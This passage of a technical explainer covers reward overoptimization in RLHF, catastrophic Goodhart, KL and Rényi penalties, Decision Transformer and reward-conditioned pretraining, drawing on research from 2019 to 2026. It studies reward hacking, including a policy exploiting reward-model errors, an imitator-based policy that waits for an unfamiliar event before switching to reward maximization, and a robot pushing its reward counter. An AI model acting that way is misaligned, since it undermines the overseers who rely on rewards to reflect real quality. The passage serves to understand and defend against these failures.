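The constants *a* and *b* depend on the proxy. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.4, for example, the gold score peaks at 1.8 when the divergence is 20 nats. By 148 nats the score is back to zero, so the tuned model is no better than the initial model.

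They found a similar curve for best-of-*n* sampling, in which a program draws *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They chose the formula for this curve using data for up to 1,000 answers, a divergence of about 6 nats. It correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 answers, or about 10 nats. Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-*n* for the same improvement, so a given number of nats doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of optimization.

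Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance, then every two-point gain in proxy score brings one point of real improvement on average. Such noise slows progress but never reverses it. Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to the proxy's errors on unfamiliar answers. For example, if longer answers were always better in the proxy's training data, it may keep rewarding length well after longer answers have stopped being better.

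Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. Policy size made surprisingly little difference, and policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion weights peaked at almost the same divergence. Because the gold model replaced human raters, the experiment leaves out any gap between what raters choose and what people want.

### The penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues ran most of these experiments without a KL penalty. When they added one, the gold score levelled off earlier but was not measurably higher at any given divergence, so stopping an unpenalized run at the right point would have worked as well. They warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

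In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), policies tuned on an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty than without one. This seems to contradict the earlier results, but the unpenalized policies had also diverged much further, as one would expect if the penalty works by stopping a run that would otherwise go too far. The penalty became unnecessary when the researchers retrained the reward model to be pessimistic about unfamiliar answers. That suggests the underlying problem is the reward model's errors, and that limiting divergence is one way to keep the policy away from them.

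A policy can safely diverge further from its starting point when its reward model has learned from more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-and-proxy design with a gold model of 70 billion weights and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable improvement grows with the square root of either the divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. The useful divergence therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so a developer with 10,000 comparisons would need about 100 million to double it.

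Removing the separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fits methods that tune a language model directly on human comparisons.

### Unlimited reward at almost no cost

Gao and colleagues' curves show a gradual decline. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines the worst case and shows that a policy can sometimes earn unlimited reward while hardly diverging from the reference model.

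Suppose a base model writes a certain worthless string with a probability of one in a million, and a flaw in the reward model gives that string a reward of ten million. All other answers have rewards near zero. Now raise the string's probability to one in a thousand and scale the others down slightly. The divergence is:

0.001 × ln(0.001 / 0.000001) + 0.999 × ln(0.999 / 0.999999) = 0.0069 − 0.0010, or about 0.006 nats

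The expected reward rises from 10 to 10,000, even though 999 out of 1,000 answers are the same as before and the other is worthless. With the β of 0.02 used for InstructGPT, the KL penalty for this change is about 0.0001 points of reward.

The gain from a single flaw of this kind is limited because the string's probability can't exceed 1. The gain becomes unlimited if the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of a reward above *t* shrinks more slowly than any exponential as *t* grows. Suppose this chance is 1 in *t*³. The table shows three ways to add about 100 to the expected reward, each relying on a rarer and more extreme output than the one before. The last column gives the KL penalty if the chance were instead e⁻ᵗ, which is a light tail.

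| Reward of the output | Original probability | New probability | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand | 10⁻¹² | 1 in 100 | 0.22 nats | about 100 nats |
| 1 million | 10⁻¹⁸ | 1 in 10,000 | 0.003 | about 100 |
| 100 million | 10⁻²⁴ | 1 in a million | 0.00004 | about 100 |

If reward has a heavy tail under the original model, the KL penalty for a given gain in expected reward shrinks towards zero as the policy gets that gain from more extreme outputs. A policy can therefore reach any expected reward with any KL penalty above zero, however small, so the penalized objective has no maximum. With a light tail, extreme outputs are so improbable under the original model that making them likely enough to produce the same gain incurs a large penalty.

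Kwa and colleagues split the reward into true utility and error. If utility has a light tail, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the base model must have almost the same average utility as that model, however high its reward. They named this outcome, high reward with little change in utility, after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

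A KL limit still restricts how often a policy misbehaves. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) notes that the probability of reward hacking stays small if both its probability in the starting model and the permitted divergence are small. In the example above, 0.006 nats allows the worthless string about once in 1,000 answers. But at 10 nats, an ordinary amount for RLHF, something the base model does one time in a million can become 76% of the policy's behaviour. Even a tight limit on frequency doesn't limit how bad the rare cases are.

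In a forum discussion of *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a commenter asked how such a policy could go unnoticed, since training can reinforce the string only if the model writes it at some point, and a reward of ten million would then stand out immediately. The post had said it could be impossible to tell the policy from the base model by watching its actions, and the authors changed "impossible" to "difficult". The objection is persuasive for ordinary RLHF. InstructGPT wrote 256,000 answers during RL training, so a one-in-a-million string would have had only about a 23% chance of appearing. The authors were more worried about future training methods that search better and are harder for people to inspect.

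### Conditioning on a high reward

Dropping the penalty and conditioning on a high reward, for instance by keeping only answers that score above a threshold, fails in much the same way. Kwa and colleagues proved that if errors are independent of utility and have a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the average utility of the kept answers back to the base model's average.

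An answer can pass a high threshold because it is very good or because the reward model has made a large error. Suppose the chance that an answer's quality exceeds *t* is e⁻ᵗ, and the chance that its error exceeds *t* is 1 in *t*³. At a threshold of 5, the two are about equally likely. At 20, a large error is about 60,000 times as likely as high quality, so nearly every answer that passes does so because of an error. Since the errors are independent of quality, those answers are only average.

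In the previous section's example of a million normal sentences and one overrated nonsensical sentence, the result of conditioning depends on the threshold. Conditioning seemed to do well at a threshold of 99 because many good sentences also passed. But no normal sentence scored above 100, so a threshold just above 100 would keep only the nonsensical one.

Light-tailed errors alone do not make conditioning on a high score safe. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly and makes errors only on mediocre ones. Quality and error both follow bell curves, but the errors are more widely spread. As a result, almost all answers with extremely high scores are mediocre ones that the model overrated. They prove that conditioning works well when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, but they doubt that real errors are independent.

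Describing RLHF as a Bayesian update therefore does not by itself protect against errors in the reward. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) writes the reward as a mixture of true acceptability and a spurious part, and points out that the formula for the optimum multiplies each answer's probability by a factor for each part. The update treats the reward as evidence, and Bayes' rule can't correct for evidence that is wrong in a way the model doesn't represent.

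### Whether real reward models have heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion weights and one with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 texts written by a chatbot with the larger one. Two of the three sets of scores looked roughly like a bell curve. The larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

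Random samples rarely reach the far end of a distribution, so they also searched for token sequences that the larger model would overrate. The chatbot was extremely unlikely to produce the best sequence they found. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would diverge by about 13 nats and gain only about 0.03 points of reward, a much worse trade-off than the ten-million string offered. They concluded that these reward models were consistent with light-tailed errors, though a stronger search might find worse errors.

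If so, catastrophic Goodhart can't explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the decline occurs because error and utility are dependent. The reward model may overrate features that people dislike.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, agree that common reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They made the tails heavier by raising one reward model's scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, which left the ranking of answers unchanged. They then tuned a small language model on the altered reward with a KL penalty. As the KL divergence grew, the altered reward kept rising, but the score from a second, stronger reward model rose and then collapsed.

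In another experiment, they trained a policy to attack an unmodified reward model with strings of tokens that didn't have to mean anything. The resulting rewards had a heavier upper tail than a bell curve. Passing raw tokens to a reward model is artificial, but the result suggests that whether a reward looks light-tailed can depend on how hard a policy searches for its flaws.

Zhang and colleagues recommend replacing KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which puts more weight on outcomes whose probability has increased by a large factor. One common version, of order 2, is the logarithm of the sum of *P*(*x*)²/*Q*(*x*), where *P* is the tuned distribution and *Q* the original. For the ten-million string it gives 0.69 nats instead of 0.006. For the three heavy-tailed cases in the table it gives about 18, 23 and 28 nats, so the penalty rises as outputs become more extreme, instead of falling.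 In their experiments, the second reward model's score generally rose and then levelled off under a Rényi penalty, without the sharp collapse.

### What an imitator cannot rule out

Even a perfectly enforced limit on divergence keeps a policy close only to the base model. The base model imitates the people who wrote its training text, and Cohen and colleagues showed that a policy can be close to the base model without being close to those people.

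Suppose a careful operator would never press a certain button. An imitator trained on the operator's records gives the button a probability of 0.001, because the records can't rule out a press. The operator's KL divergence from the imitator is only 0.001 nats, so the prediction is excellent. But a policy that presses the button one time in a thousand has zero KL divergence from the imitator and infinite KL divergence from the operator.

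Cohen and colleagues proved that even an ideal Bayesian imitator has the same weakness, so better learning does not remove it. Their imitator gives a weight to every computer program that could have produced the behaviour it has seen, and the weight halves with each additional bit of program length.

If the operator's records contain no snow, two programs can fit them equally well. One behaves like the operator in all weather. The other behaves like the operator until the first snowfall and maximizes reward from then on. The records can't change the programs' relative weights, so if the second program is 20 bits longer, it keeps about a millionth of the first one's weight (1 in 2²⁰). When the first snow falls, the imitator must therefore assign a probability of at least roughly one in a million to the operator starting to maximize reward.

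A policy can use that chance by waiting for snow and then following the second program. Its total divergence from the imitator is about ln(2²⁰), or 13.9 nats. The total stays near that figure however long the policy goes on maximizing reward, because soon after the switch the imitator also assigns high probability to reward-maximizing actions. The argument works best for simple behaviour, since a complicated plan needs a longer program, which starts with less weight. Maximizing reward counts as simple because it has a short description, even if working out how to do it takes an enormous amount of computation.

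More data helps very little, because a longer record that includes snow will still be missing something else. Cohen and colleagues proved that, as the record lengthens, the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

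Like Everitt and Hutter's earlier analysis, the theorem assumes an optimizer and describes what it could do. It concludes that a moderate KL limit would not reliably stop such an optimizer. It doesn't show that tuning turns a language model into a reward maximizer.

### The teacher that fell silent

Cohen and colleagues looked for a milder version of the effect in Mixtral, an open language model. They had it write a conversation between a teacher and a student. An unmodified copy wrote the student's lines, and they used reinforcement learning to tune the policy that wrote the teacher's. A small network scored how positive each of the student's replies was, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received this score as a reward. The conversation ended at 256 tokens.

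Once the policy found a good enough strategy, the reward outweighed the usual fixed penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this kept the policy from learning anything. So they built a network whose divergence from Mixtral over a whole conversation could not exceed a set limit, either 10 or 20 nats.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the tuned teacher learned to say nothing rather than to be kind or encouraging. The student then tended to say nothing either, and the scoring network gave empty replies a neutral score of 0.5. Empty turns use few tokens, so a silent conversation has room for many more of these rewards than a real one. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more turns. A budget of 10 nats was too small to guarantee silence, but the teacher used most of it to make silence more likely, with moderate success.

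Most of the KL divergence came from the first few turns. After several empty lines, Mixtral itself predicts more empty lines, so staying silent adds almost no divergence. Longer conversations with the same total KL budget contained at least as large a share of empty turns, even though the divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to think about total divergence rather than divergence per token.

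They also asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to compare pairs of transcripts:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral and the 10-nat teacher | Mixtral, 84.7% | Mixtral, 71.0% |
| Mixtral and the 20-nat teacher | Mixtral, 88.7% | Mixtral, 96.0% |
| The 10-nat and 20-nat teachers | 10-nat, 82.3% | 10-nat, 85.7% |

A policy that always did something the base model does about once in 22,000 times would have a divergence of 10 nats from the base model. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly ignores a student's remarks. If they are right, the tuned teacher's behaviour was further from human behaviour than from Mixtral's, as the theory predicts.

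The experiment supports only part of the theory. In it, a policy steered an imitator into simple behaviour that people rarely show. But that behaviour was silence, which is simple for reasons unrelated to reward, so the experiment doesn't test the claim that reward-maximizing behaviour is simple in general. It also doesn't show whether the policy planned to get more reward or had only acquired a habit that scored well.

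### Bounded rewards and cautious imitators

Capping the reward is the simplest defence against the errors that Kwa and colleagues describe. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) proposes using as the reward the predicted probability that a person would prefer the new answer to a reference answer. This can't exceed 1, so raising the ten-million string's probability to one in a thousand would add at most 0.001 to the expected reward. The cap has a drawback when real outcomes are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an AI that trades stocks. A capped reward would give it no reason to care about huge gains or losses beyond the cap.

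Capping the reward doesn't help with the problem Cohen and colleagues found, because their theorem and experiment already use rewards between 0 and 1. Replacing KL divergence with Rényi divergence doesn't help much either, because a policy that always takes a course of action the imitator gave a one-in-a-million chance diverges from the imitator by 13.8 nats on both measures.

Another idea is to penalize changes in the situations a policy reaches instead of changes in its actions, because a small change in steering can send a car off a cliff. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested such penalties in four small simulated worlds. The researchers looked for a penalty strength that would rank a policy trained on the true reward above both a cautious policy and one that exploited the reward. In one world, no strength worked in any run.

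Cohen and colleagues propose a different imitator, which keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the operator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If three hypotheses put the chance of pressing the button at 0.3, 0.2 and 0, the imitator uses 0. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability. As long as the true description of the operator is in the set, a policy's divergence from this imitator is at least as large as its divergence from the operator, so anything the operator would never do is ruled out.

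Nobody yet knows how to build such an imitator at a practical cost. In an online discussion of Cohen and colleagues' paper, a commenter also objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do something they could not do themselves. People can recognize a won chess game or a cure for malaria as good even if no person would have taken the steps that led to it. Cohen and colleagues accept that any such restriction could limit superhuman performance, though they expect results somewhat better than human.

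Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, drop the requirement to stay close to an imitator. Their agent always receives rewards between 0 and 1, but believes that a reward as low as −*L* is possible, where *L* is a large number. In a familiar situation, it has learned to expect high rewards. In a new one, it can't rule out a disaster, so its expected reward falls. If the expected reward drops to −1 or below, a trusted mentor takes over. With *L* at 999, a 0.2% chance of permanent disaster is enough for the mentor to take over.

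They proved that if *L* is large enough, the agent will never be the first to bring about a given simple kind of event. They also proved that it eventually performs at least about as well as its best mentor, while needing help less and less often. But the agent is an idealization that no computer could run exactly. It also can't tell good surprises from bad ones, so it may be unable to achieve anything that its mentors could not. And it might build a successor without the same restraint, and a mentor who took over later could be unable to stop that successor.

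## Decision Transformer: reward as an input instead of a target

The methods described so far all train a model to raise its reward, with or without a restraint. A return-conditioned model instead takes the desired total reward as an input and learns to predict the actions that went with that total in its training data. Its operator can ask for a high total or a low one. The model learns a good deal about reward, but its basic training objective doesn't favour getting more of it.

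### Commands learned in hindsight

In *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, Schmidhuber (2019) proposed swapping the usual roles of reward and action. A standard agent predicts how much reward its actions will bring and uses those predictions to choose an action. Schmidhuber's agent receives a command such as "get so much reward within so much time" and outputs an action.

The training examples come from looking back at what the agent did. Between any two moments in a run, the agent collected some amount of reward, so its actions show how to obey a command to collect exactly that much reward in that much time. A run of 1,000 steps therefore provides about half a million examples.

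*Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a tiny environment. From the starting state, one move gives a reward of 2 but leads to a state whose only exit gives a reward of −1. The other move gives a reward of 1 and ends the run. An agent commanded to earn a total reward of 1 should make the second move if it is given one step and the first if it is given two.

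Kumar, Peng and Levine independently developed nearly the same method in *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (2019). They pointed out that a mediocre run is an ideal example of how to get a mediocre amount of reward, even though it is a bad example of how to get the most. This method can learn from anyone's recordings, whereas ordinary imitation needs recordings of experts.

Srivastava and colleagues wrote that their method "does not formally maximize expected returns". To get high scores anyway, they had the agent practise in a loop. They trained it only on its best runs, then told it to aim for returns between the average of the top runs and one standard deviation above that average. Across four simulated tasks, the agent beat established reinforcement learning algorithms on one, learned much more slowly on another and had mixed results on the other two.

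They then tested whether a trained agent still followed its commands. They asked an agent that lands a simulated spacecraft for a range of returns, and the correlation between the requested and obtained returns was about 0.98. The agent could still land badly when given a low target return, although most of its later training had used runs with close to the maximum return.

### A sequence of returns, states and actions

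*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu et al., 2021) applied the idea to the type of network used in GPT models. The model learned only from a fixed set of recordings, with no practice, much as a base model learns from a fixed body of text.

Each recorded step becomes three tokens: the return-to-go, the state and the action. The return-to-go at step *t* is the sum of all rewards from that step until the end of the run:

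return-to-go at *t* = *r*(*t*) + *r*(*t* + 1) + … + *r*(*T*)

Suppose the can-collecting robot picks up one can in the first step, none in the second and two in the third. Its returns-to-go are 3, 2 and 2, so the recording reads: 3, first state, first action, 2, second state, second action, 2, third state, third action.

The network reads this sequence and predicts each action from what comes before it. For games with a fixed set of moves, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the recorded action, as in pretraining. Training therefore penalizes the network for favoring a better action than the recorded one. Suppose a low-scoring recording shows the robot waiting. A network that gives waiting a probability of 0.1, because searching would earn more, has a loss of 2.30, while one that gives it 0.9 has a loss of 0.11.

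At run time, the operator supplies the first return-to-go. If the operator asks for 3 and the first action earns 1, the program lowers the request to 2 and feeds it to the model with the new state. The program repeats this after each action until the run ends.

Chen and colleagues tested the model on four Atari games, using 500,000 recorded steps, or 1% of what an earlier agent had produced while learning to play. They compared it with plain imitation and with conservative Q-learning, a leading method that estimates the long-run value of each action and deliberately leans towards low estimates. In the table, 0 is random play and 100 is a professional player:

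| Game | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-learning | Plain imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 |

The Breakout score varied widely between training runs. On nine datasets of simulated walking and running robots, Decision Transformer averaged 74.7, conservative Q-learning 63.9 and plain imitation 46.4, where 100 is an expert's score.

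In another test, the agent had to pick up a key in one room, cross a second room and open a door in a third. It earned a reward only at the door. After training on 10,000 runs of random actions, Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time and conservative Q-learning 13.3%.

Much of this success could come from imitating the good runs. When Chen and colleagues trained a plain imitator on only the most successful runs, it did as well as Decision Transformer on the key task and on many of the robot tasks. On Atari, where data was scarce, it did much worse than Decision Transformer, scoring 28.5 on Breakout when trained on the best 10% of runs. So when there were few recordings, Decision Transformer also learned something useful about the game from the bad runs.

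### Modelling reward without pursuing it

When Chen and colleagues varied the requested return, the achieved return was highly correlated with it on every task. The two matched almost perfectly in Pong and two of the robot tasks. In Seaquest, the model could exceed the best score in its data when they requested a higher one.

Another version of Decision Transformer, trained for the key task, predicted the return as well as the actions. Its estimate of the chance of success changed during the run, and its attention concentrated on the steps where the agent picked up the key or reached the door.

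A Decision Transformer represents reward in detail, and one version predicted it explicitly. But when its operator asks for a low score, it uses what it has learned to get one. A system can therefore model reward well without trying to maximize it.

Decision Transformer shows that a system can know about reward without trying to maximize it, but not how often this happens in other systems. Chen and colleagues separated the two deliberately, by making the return an input and by training on both good and bad play. Ordinary reinforcement learning has no such input, and it strengthens only behavior that scores well. Still, the result shows that when a language model learns about rewards and graders from its training text, that knowledge is not in itself evidence that the model is trying to score well.

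### The gamble

The method has a serious flaw when luck affects the outcome. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 1, while another gives 10 with a probability of 5% and −5 otherwise, for an average of 0.5 − 4.75 = −4.25. A reward maximizer would always take the first action.

A return-conditioned model follows Bayes' rule, as Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, spelled out:

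P(action given return) = P(action) × P(return given action) / P(return)

The first factor on the right is how often the recorded player took the action. If the player chose each action half the time, a return of 10 followed a gamble in 2.5% of the recordings and never followed the safe action. When asked for a return of 10, the model therefore gambles every time and loses 4.25 on average, which is worse than the 1 it gets by taking the safe action when asked for 1.

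The recordings that ended with 10 leave out the gambles that failed, so the gamble always wins in them. In the earlier example, a Bayesian update on reward favoured searching over answering from memory for the same reason.

A Decision Transformer can miss even a modest target return. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a game with a safe action that always pays 1 and a gamble that pays exactly 1 half the time but averages −2.5. If the player in the training data chose the two equally often, a third of the runs that earned 1 were lucky gambles. A model trained on this data and asked for 1 therefore gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17.

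More data doesn't help, because the model is already predicting the recordings correctly. Paster and colleagues showed this with a simplified version of the sliding puzzle 2048, in which new tiles appear at random. The return-conditioned model won about 60% of its games at best, and training it on the full dataset of 5 million steps instead of 5% of it made no difference.

To fix this, they sorted the recorded runs into groups so that knowing a run's group doesn't help predict how the environment will respond to an action. They then labelled each run with its group's average return. In the first gamble, every run that gambled would be labelled −4.25, even if it won 10, and every safe run would be labelled 1. The highest return available to request is then 1, which produces the safe action. With these labels, the model won about 80% of its 2048 games. In Connect Four, it could reliably win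 or lose, depending on the return requested.

Schmidhuber had already suggested using expected rewards as commands when the environment is random, but these are hard to estimate. Paster and colleagues' method has to learn to predict the environment, and they warn that it may fail where no good predictor is available.

### When requests succeed

Paster and colleagues proved that a model trained on unlimited data can reliably achieve an outcome only if knowing that outcome in advance reveals nothing more about how the environment will respond. A return of 10 fails this test because knowing it in advance reveals that the gamble will win. Every outcome in the recordings passes if the environment involves no chance.

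Brandfonbrener and colleagues worked out how far a model can fall short when there is a little chance. Let ε be the largest probability that a step turns out differently from its usual result, α the share of recordings that reached the requested return, and *H* the number of steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. If the request falls as rewards arrive, then:

requested return − expected return ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × *H*²

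Suppose a task has 10 steps, one step in 10,000 goes differently by chance, and 10% of recordings reached the requested return. The shortfall is then at most 0.0001 × 12 × 100 = 0.12. If only one recording in 10,000 reached that return, it is as rare as the chance deviations and may well have come from one. The bound then rises to about 100, which guarantees nothing because the return can't exceed 10.

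Sometimes no target reward will make the model reliably choose the best action. Suppose a good action yields a reward of 1 in 99% of cases, a bad action yields 1 in 1% of cases, and both otherwise yield 0. If the player in the training data took the good action only 1% of the time, each action accounts for half the runs with a reward of 1. Given a target of 1, the model takes each action half the time and averages 0.5, while always taking the good action would average 0.99.

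Rare returns are a problem even in a deterministic environment. Brandfonbrener and colleagues constructed a case in which the model chooses the better first move only when asked for a very high return. In a 20-step version, fewer than one recording in ten billion reaches such a return. Methods based on dynamic programming, which calculate the value of long plans from single steps, need recordings of each useful step but not of a whole successful run.

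For the same reason, return-conditioned models often fail at "stitching", or combining parts of different recordings. Suppose some recordings start at home, reach the station and board a slow train, while others start at the office, reach the same station and board an express. A good plan from home is to go to the station and take the express. But no recording that starts at home ends with an early arrival, so a request to arrive early from home matches nothing in the data.

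Neural networks can sometimes fill such gaps. Chen and colleagues trained a model on random walks through a network of 20 points and asked it for short routes. It found routes close to the shortest possible, and 15.8% of them combined pieces of different walks, which is called stitching. But Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that dynamic programming did much better in maze tasks that depend on stitching. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls stitching the central limitation.

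Return-conditioning did well in their tests when the recordings were few but good, as with 25 human demonstrations of a robot hand turning a pen. They concluded that it is an excellent practical choice under the right conditions but unlikely to be a general solution.

### Actions mistaken for evidence

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, found a related problem that affects any predictor used to choose actions. Suppose one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens that one. A model learns from recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

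In these recordings, every open box contains a prize. When the model acts on its own, it picks each box half the time, since the expert did. It then predicts with certainty that the box it picked contains a prize, although the true chance is 50%. The expert's choice was evidence of where the prize was, and the model treats its own choice the same way.

Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. Their example is an imagined restaurant chatbot that says cheeseburgers are on the menu and then treats its own statement as a fact about the menu.

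The remedy is to treat the model's own actions as causal interventions, so that the model updates on an action's results but not on the fact that it took the action. Opening box 1 then leaves the chance of a prize at 50% until the model looks inside. This requires knowing what caused what in the recordings, which the recordings alone may not be enough to determine.

Requesting a return can produce the same delusion. The operator chooses the request, but the model conditions on it as if it were an observation. If the operator requests the prize, the model acts as though the hidden facts were favourable. The problem shrinks when the model's observations contain enough information to infer those facts.

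### Robots that take an advantage label

By 2025, the company Physical Intelligence was using a descendant of the method to train robots for household and factory work. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that controls a robot based on camera images and a written instruction. Its reward input is a single yes-or-no label for whether an action was better than usual.

A second, smaller network supplies the labels. It learns to predict how many steps remain until the task succeeds. If that number falls by more than expected after an action, the action has a high advantage and gets the good label. The robot model then learns from all the recordings, including failures, with the label as an extra input. At run time, the model receives the good label.

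Amin and colleagues first trained the model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. They then let robots practise each task, with people sometimes stepping in to correct mistakes, and trained the model again on the results. On some of the hardest tasks, the full method more than doubled the rate at which the robots completed tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption.

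The method can also amplify the label. If *w* sets the strength, the new probability of an action is proportional to:

P(action) × ( P(action given the good label) / P(action) )^*w*

Suppose the robot has two possible actions in some situation, and one of them makes up 20% of all recorded actions there but 40% of those with the good label. The robot takes that action 40% of the time with *w* at 1, which is ordinary conditioning, and 64% of the time with *w* at 2.

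A yes-or-no label reduces the problem with gambles, because a large win counts no more than a small one. In the first example, the safe action always beats the average, and the gamble beats it 5% of the time. If both are equally common in the recordings, a model asked for a good action chooses the safe action about 95% of the time.

The label works less well for a gamble that usually wins a little and occasionally loses a lot. A gamble that pays 2 in 95% of cases and loses 100 otherwise averages −3.1 but nearly always earns the good label, so the model still gambles 49% of the time. *Value as Memory* (2026), which uses a similar label for robots, notes that this kind of conditioning is guaranteed to improve on the recorded behaviour if actions with a higher advantage are more likely to count as good. That condition holds here, but the improvement is tiny.

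Later work has tried to strengthen the label's effect. *ROVE* (2026), which trains humanoid robots to handle objects, compares the movements the model predicts under the good and bad labels, then pushes the robot's movement further in the good direction. *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (2026) reports that, averaged over 20 benchmark tasks, the label often has little effect on how simple advantage-conditioned policies act. Their training loss hardly depends on the label, so training does little to make the network use it.

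Researchers had met this problem in 2019. Srivastava et al. and Kumar et al. both got better results by multiplying the command into the network's internal signals, which made the command harder to ignore. A return-conditioned design therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will aim for a low return when asked, and developers have to test whether it does.

### Always asking for the most

One objection is that nobody wants a low score. The tutorial *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes requesting the maximum score to get the best action. If the operator always does this, the system might seem to be a reward maximizer after all.

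The objection is largely right in a world without chance. Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved that if some recordings reach the best possible return, a perfectly trained model will achieve that return when asked for it. Its behaviour alone would then be indistinguishable from a maximizer's.

The maximizing, however, comes from the request. Kumar and colleagues made this precise by starting from the goal of maximizing return under a limit on KL divergence and splitting the solution into two parts. The policy learns which actions went with each return, with no preference among returns. The preference is entirely in how often the operator requests each return *Z*:

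P(requesting *Z*) is proportional to P(*Z* in the recordings) × exp(*Z*/β)

In the earlier example of three answers with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, an operator could request a reward of 0 in 40% of cases, 1 in 39% and 2 in 21%. The model would then give each answer at the same rate as a model tuned by reward with a KL penalty at β = 1. So return-conditioning can produce the same behaviour as tuning by reward, but it leaves the preference for reward outside the network, where an operator can change it without retraining.

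When outcomes depend partly on luck, asking the model for the highest return makes it gamble recklessly instead of maximizing expected return. Paster and colleagues average out the luck, which makes the objection stronger again, because asking for the highest return then means asking for the behaviour with the best expected return in the recordings.

Requesting a high return can also lead to tampering, the danger that early writers on reward had in mind. Suppose the can-collecting robot's recordings include one run in which its gripper pushed the counter on the bin to 1,000. The robot will collect cans if asked for 5, but it will push the counter if asked for 1,000, because that is how the recorded robot got 1,000. If no recording shows tampering, a request for 1,000 matches nothing in the data, and the result depends on how the network generalizes. Chen and colleagues made such requests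 in two of the Atari games, asking for about five times the best return in the data.

Agents can also lose the ability to produce very low returns on command, as some of Srivastava and colleagues' agents did after training that kept only the best runs. Schmidhuber proposed going further and, once an agent has learned to succeed, training a smaller network to copy its successful runs without any command input. That network's tendency toward high scores is built in by training, and its operator can no longer request a lower score.

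## Language models trained on text labelled by reward

A language model can take reward as an input, much as a return-conditioned game player does. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) labelled pretraining text as good or bad, trained a model to predict the labelled text, and then prompted it with the "good" label. Korbak had led the 2022 proof that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty amounts to a Bayesian update. Labelling can make such an update through prediction alone.

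### Good and bad tags

A base model learns to imitate insults, leaked addresses and sloppy code along with everything else in its training text. Deleting such text can make the model less capable. Korbak and colleagues wanted the model to learn from this text without imitating it.

In conditional training, a program splits each document into segments, which are sentences for ordinary text and lines for code. An automatic scorer rates each segment, and the program puts a "good" tag in front of those above a threshold and a "bad" tag in front of the rest. The network learns to predict the whole sequence, tags included, with the usual pretraining loss. To generate text, a program supplies the "good" tag and sets the probability of the "bad" tag to zero. Earlier researchers had tagged whole documents, but tagging each segment worked substantially better.

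The scorers stood in for human preferences on three tasks. A classifier trained on people's judgments of online comments rated offensiveness, a detector counted pieces of personal information, and a style checker counted violations of Python's formatting rules. Each model had 124 million weights and trained on 3.3 billion tokens. Korbak and colleagues compared five ways of using the scores:

| Method | Use of the scores | Result |
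|---|---|---|
| Conditional training | Tags each segment | Among the best trade-offs between clean text and ability on all three tasks |
| Filtering | Drops low-scoring documents | Much cleaner text, but a large loss of ability on two tasks |
| Unlikelihood training | Makes the tokens of low-scoring segments less probable | Worked well for offensiveness, but only slightly for the other two |
| Reward-weighted regression | Gives high-scoring segments more weight | Slightly cleaner text, with a significant loss of ability |
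| Advantage-weighted regression | Weights segments by how far they beat a predicted score | Similar to reward-weighted regression |

Conditional training cut the average offensiveness score to 0.0011, from 0.0141 for a model pretrained in the ordinary way, and the score was still falling when training ended. The conditionally trained model matched the ordinary one on a reading test and came close on a set of language-understanding tasks. It did worse at writing working programs, where filtering was the better method.

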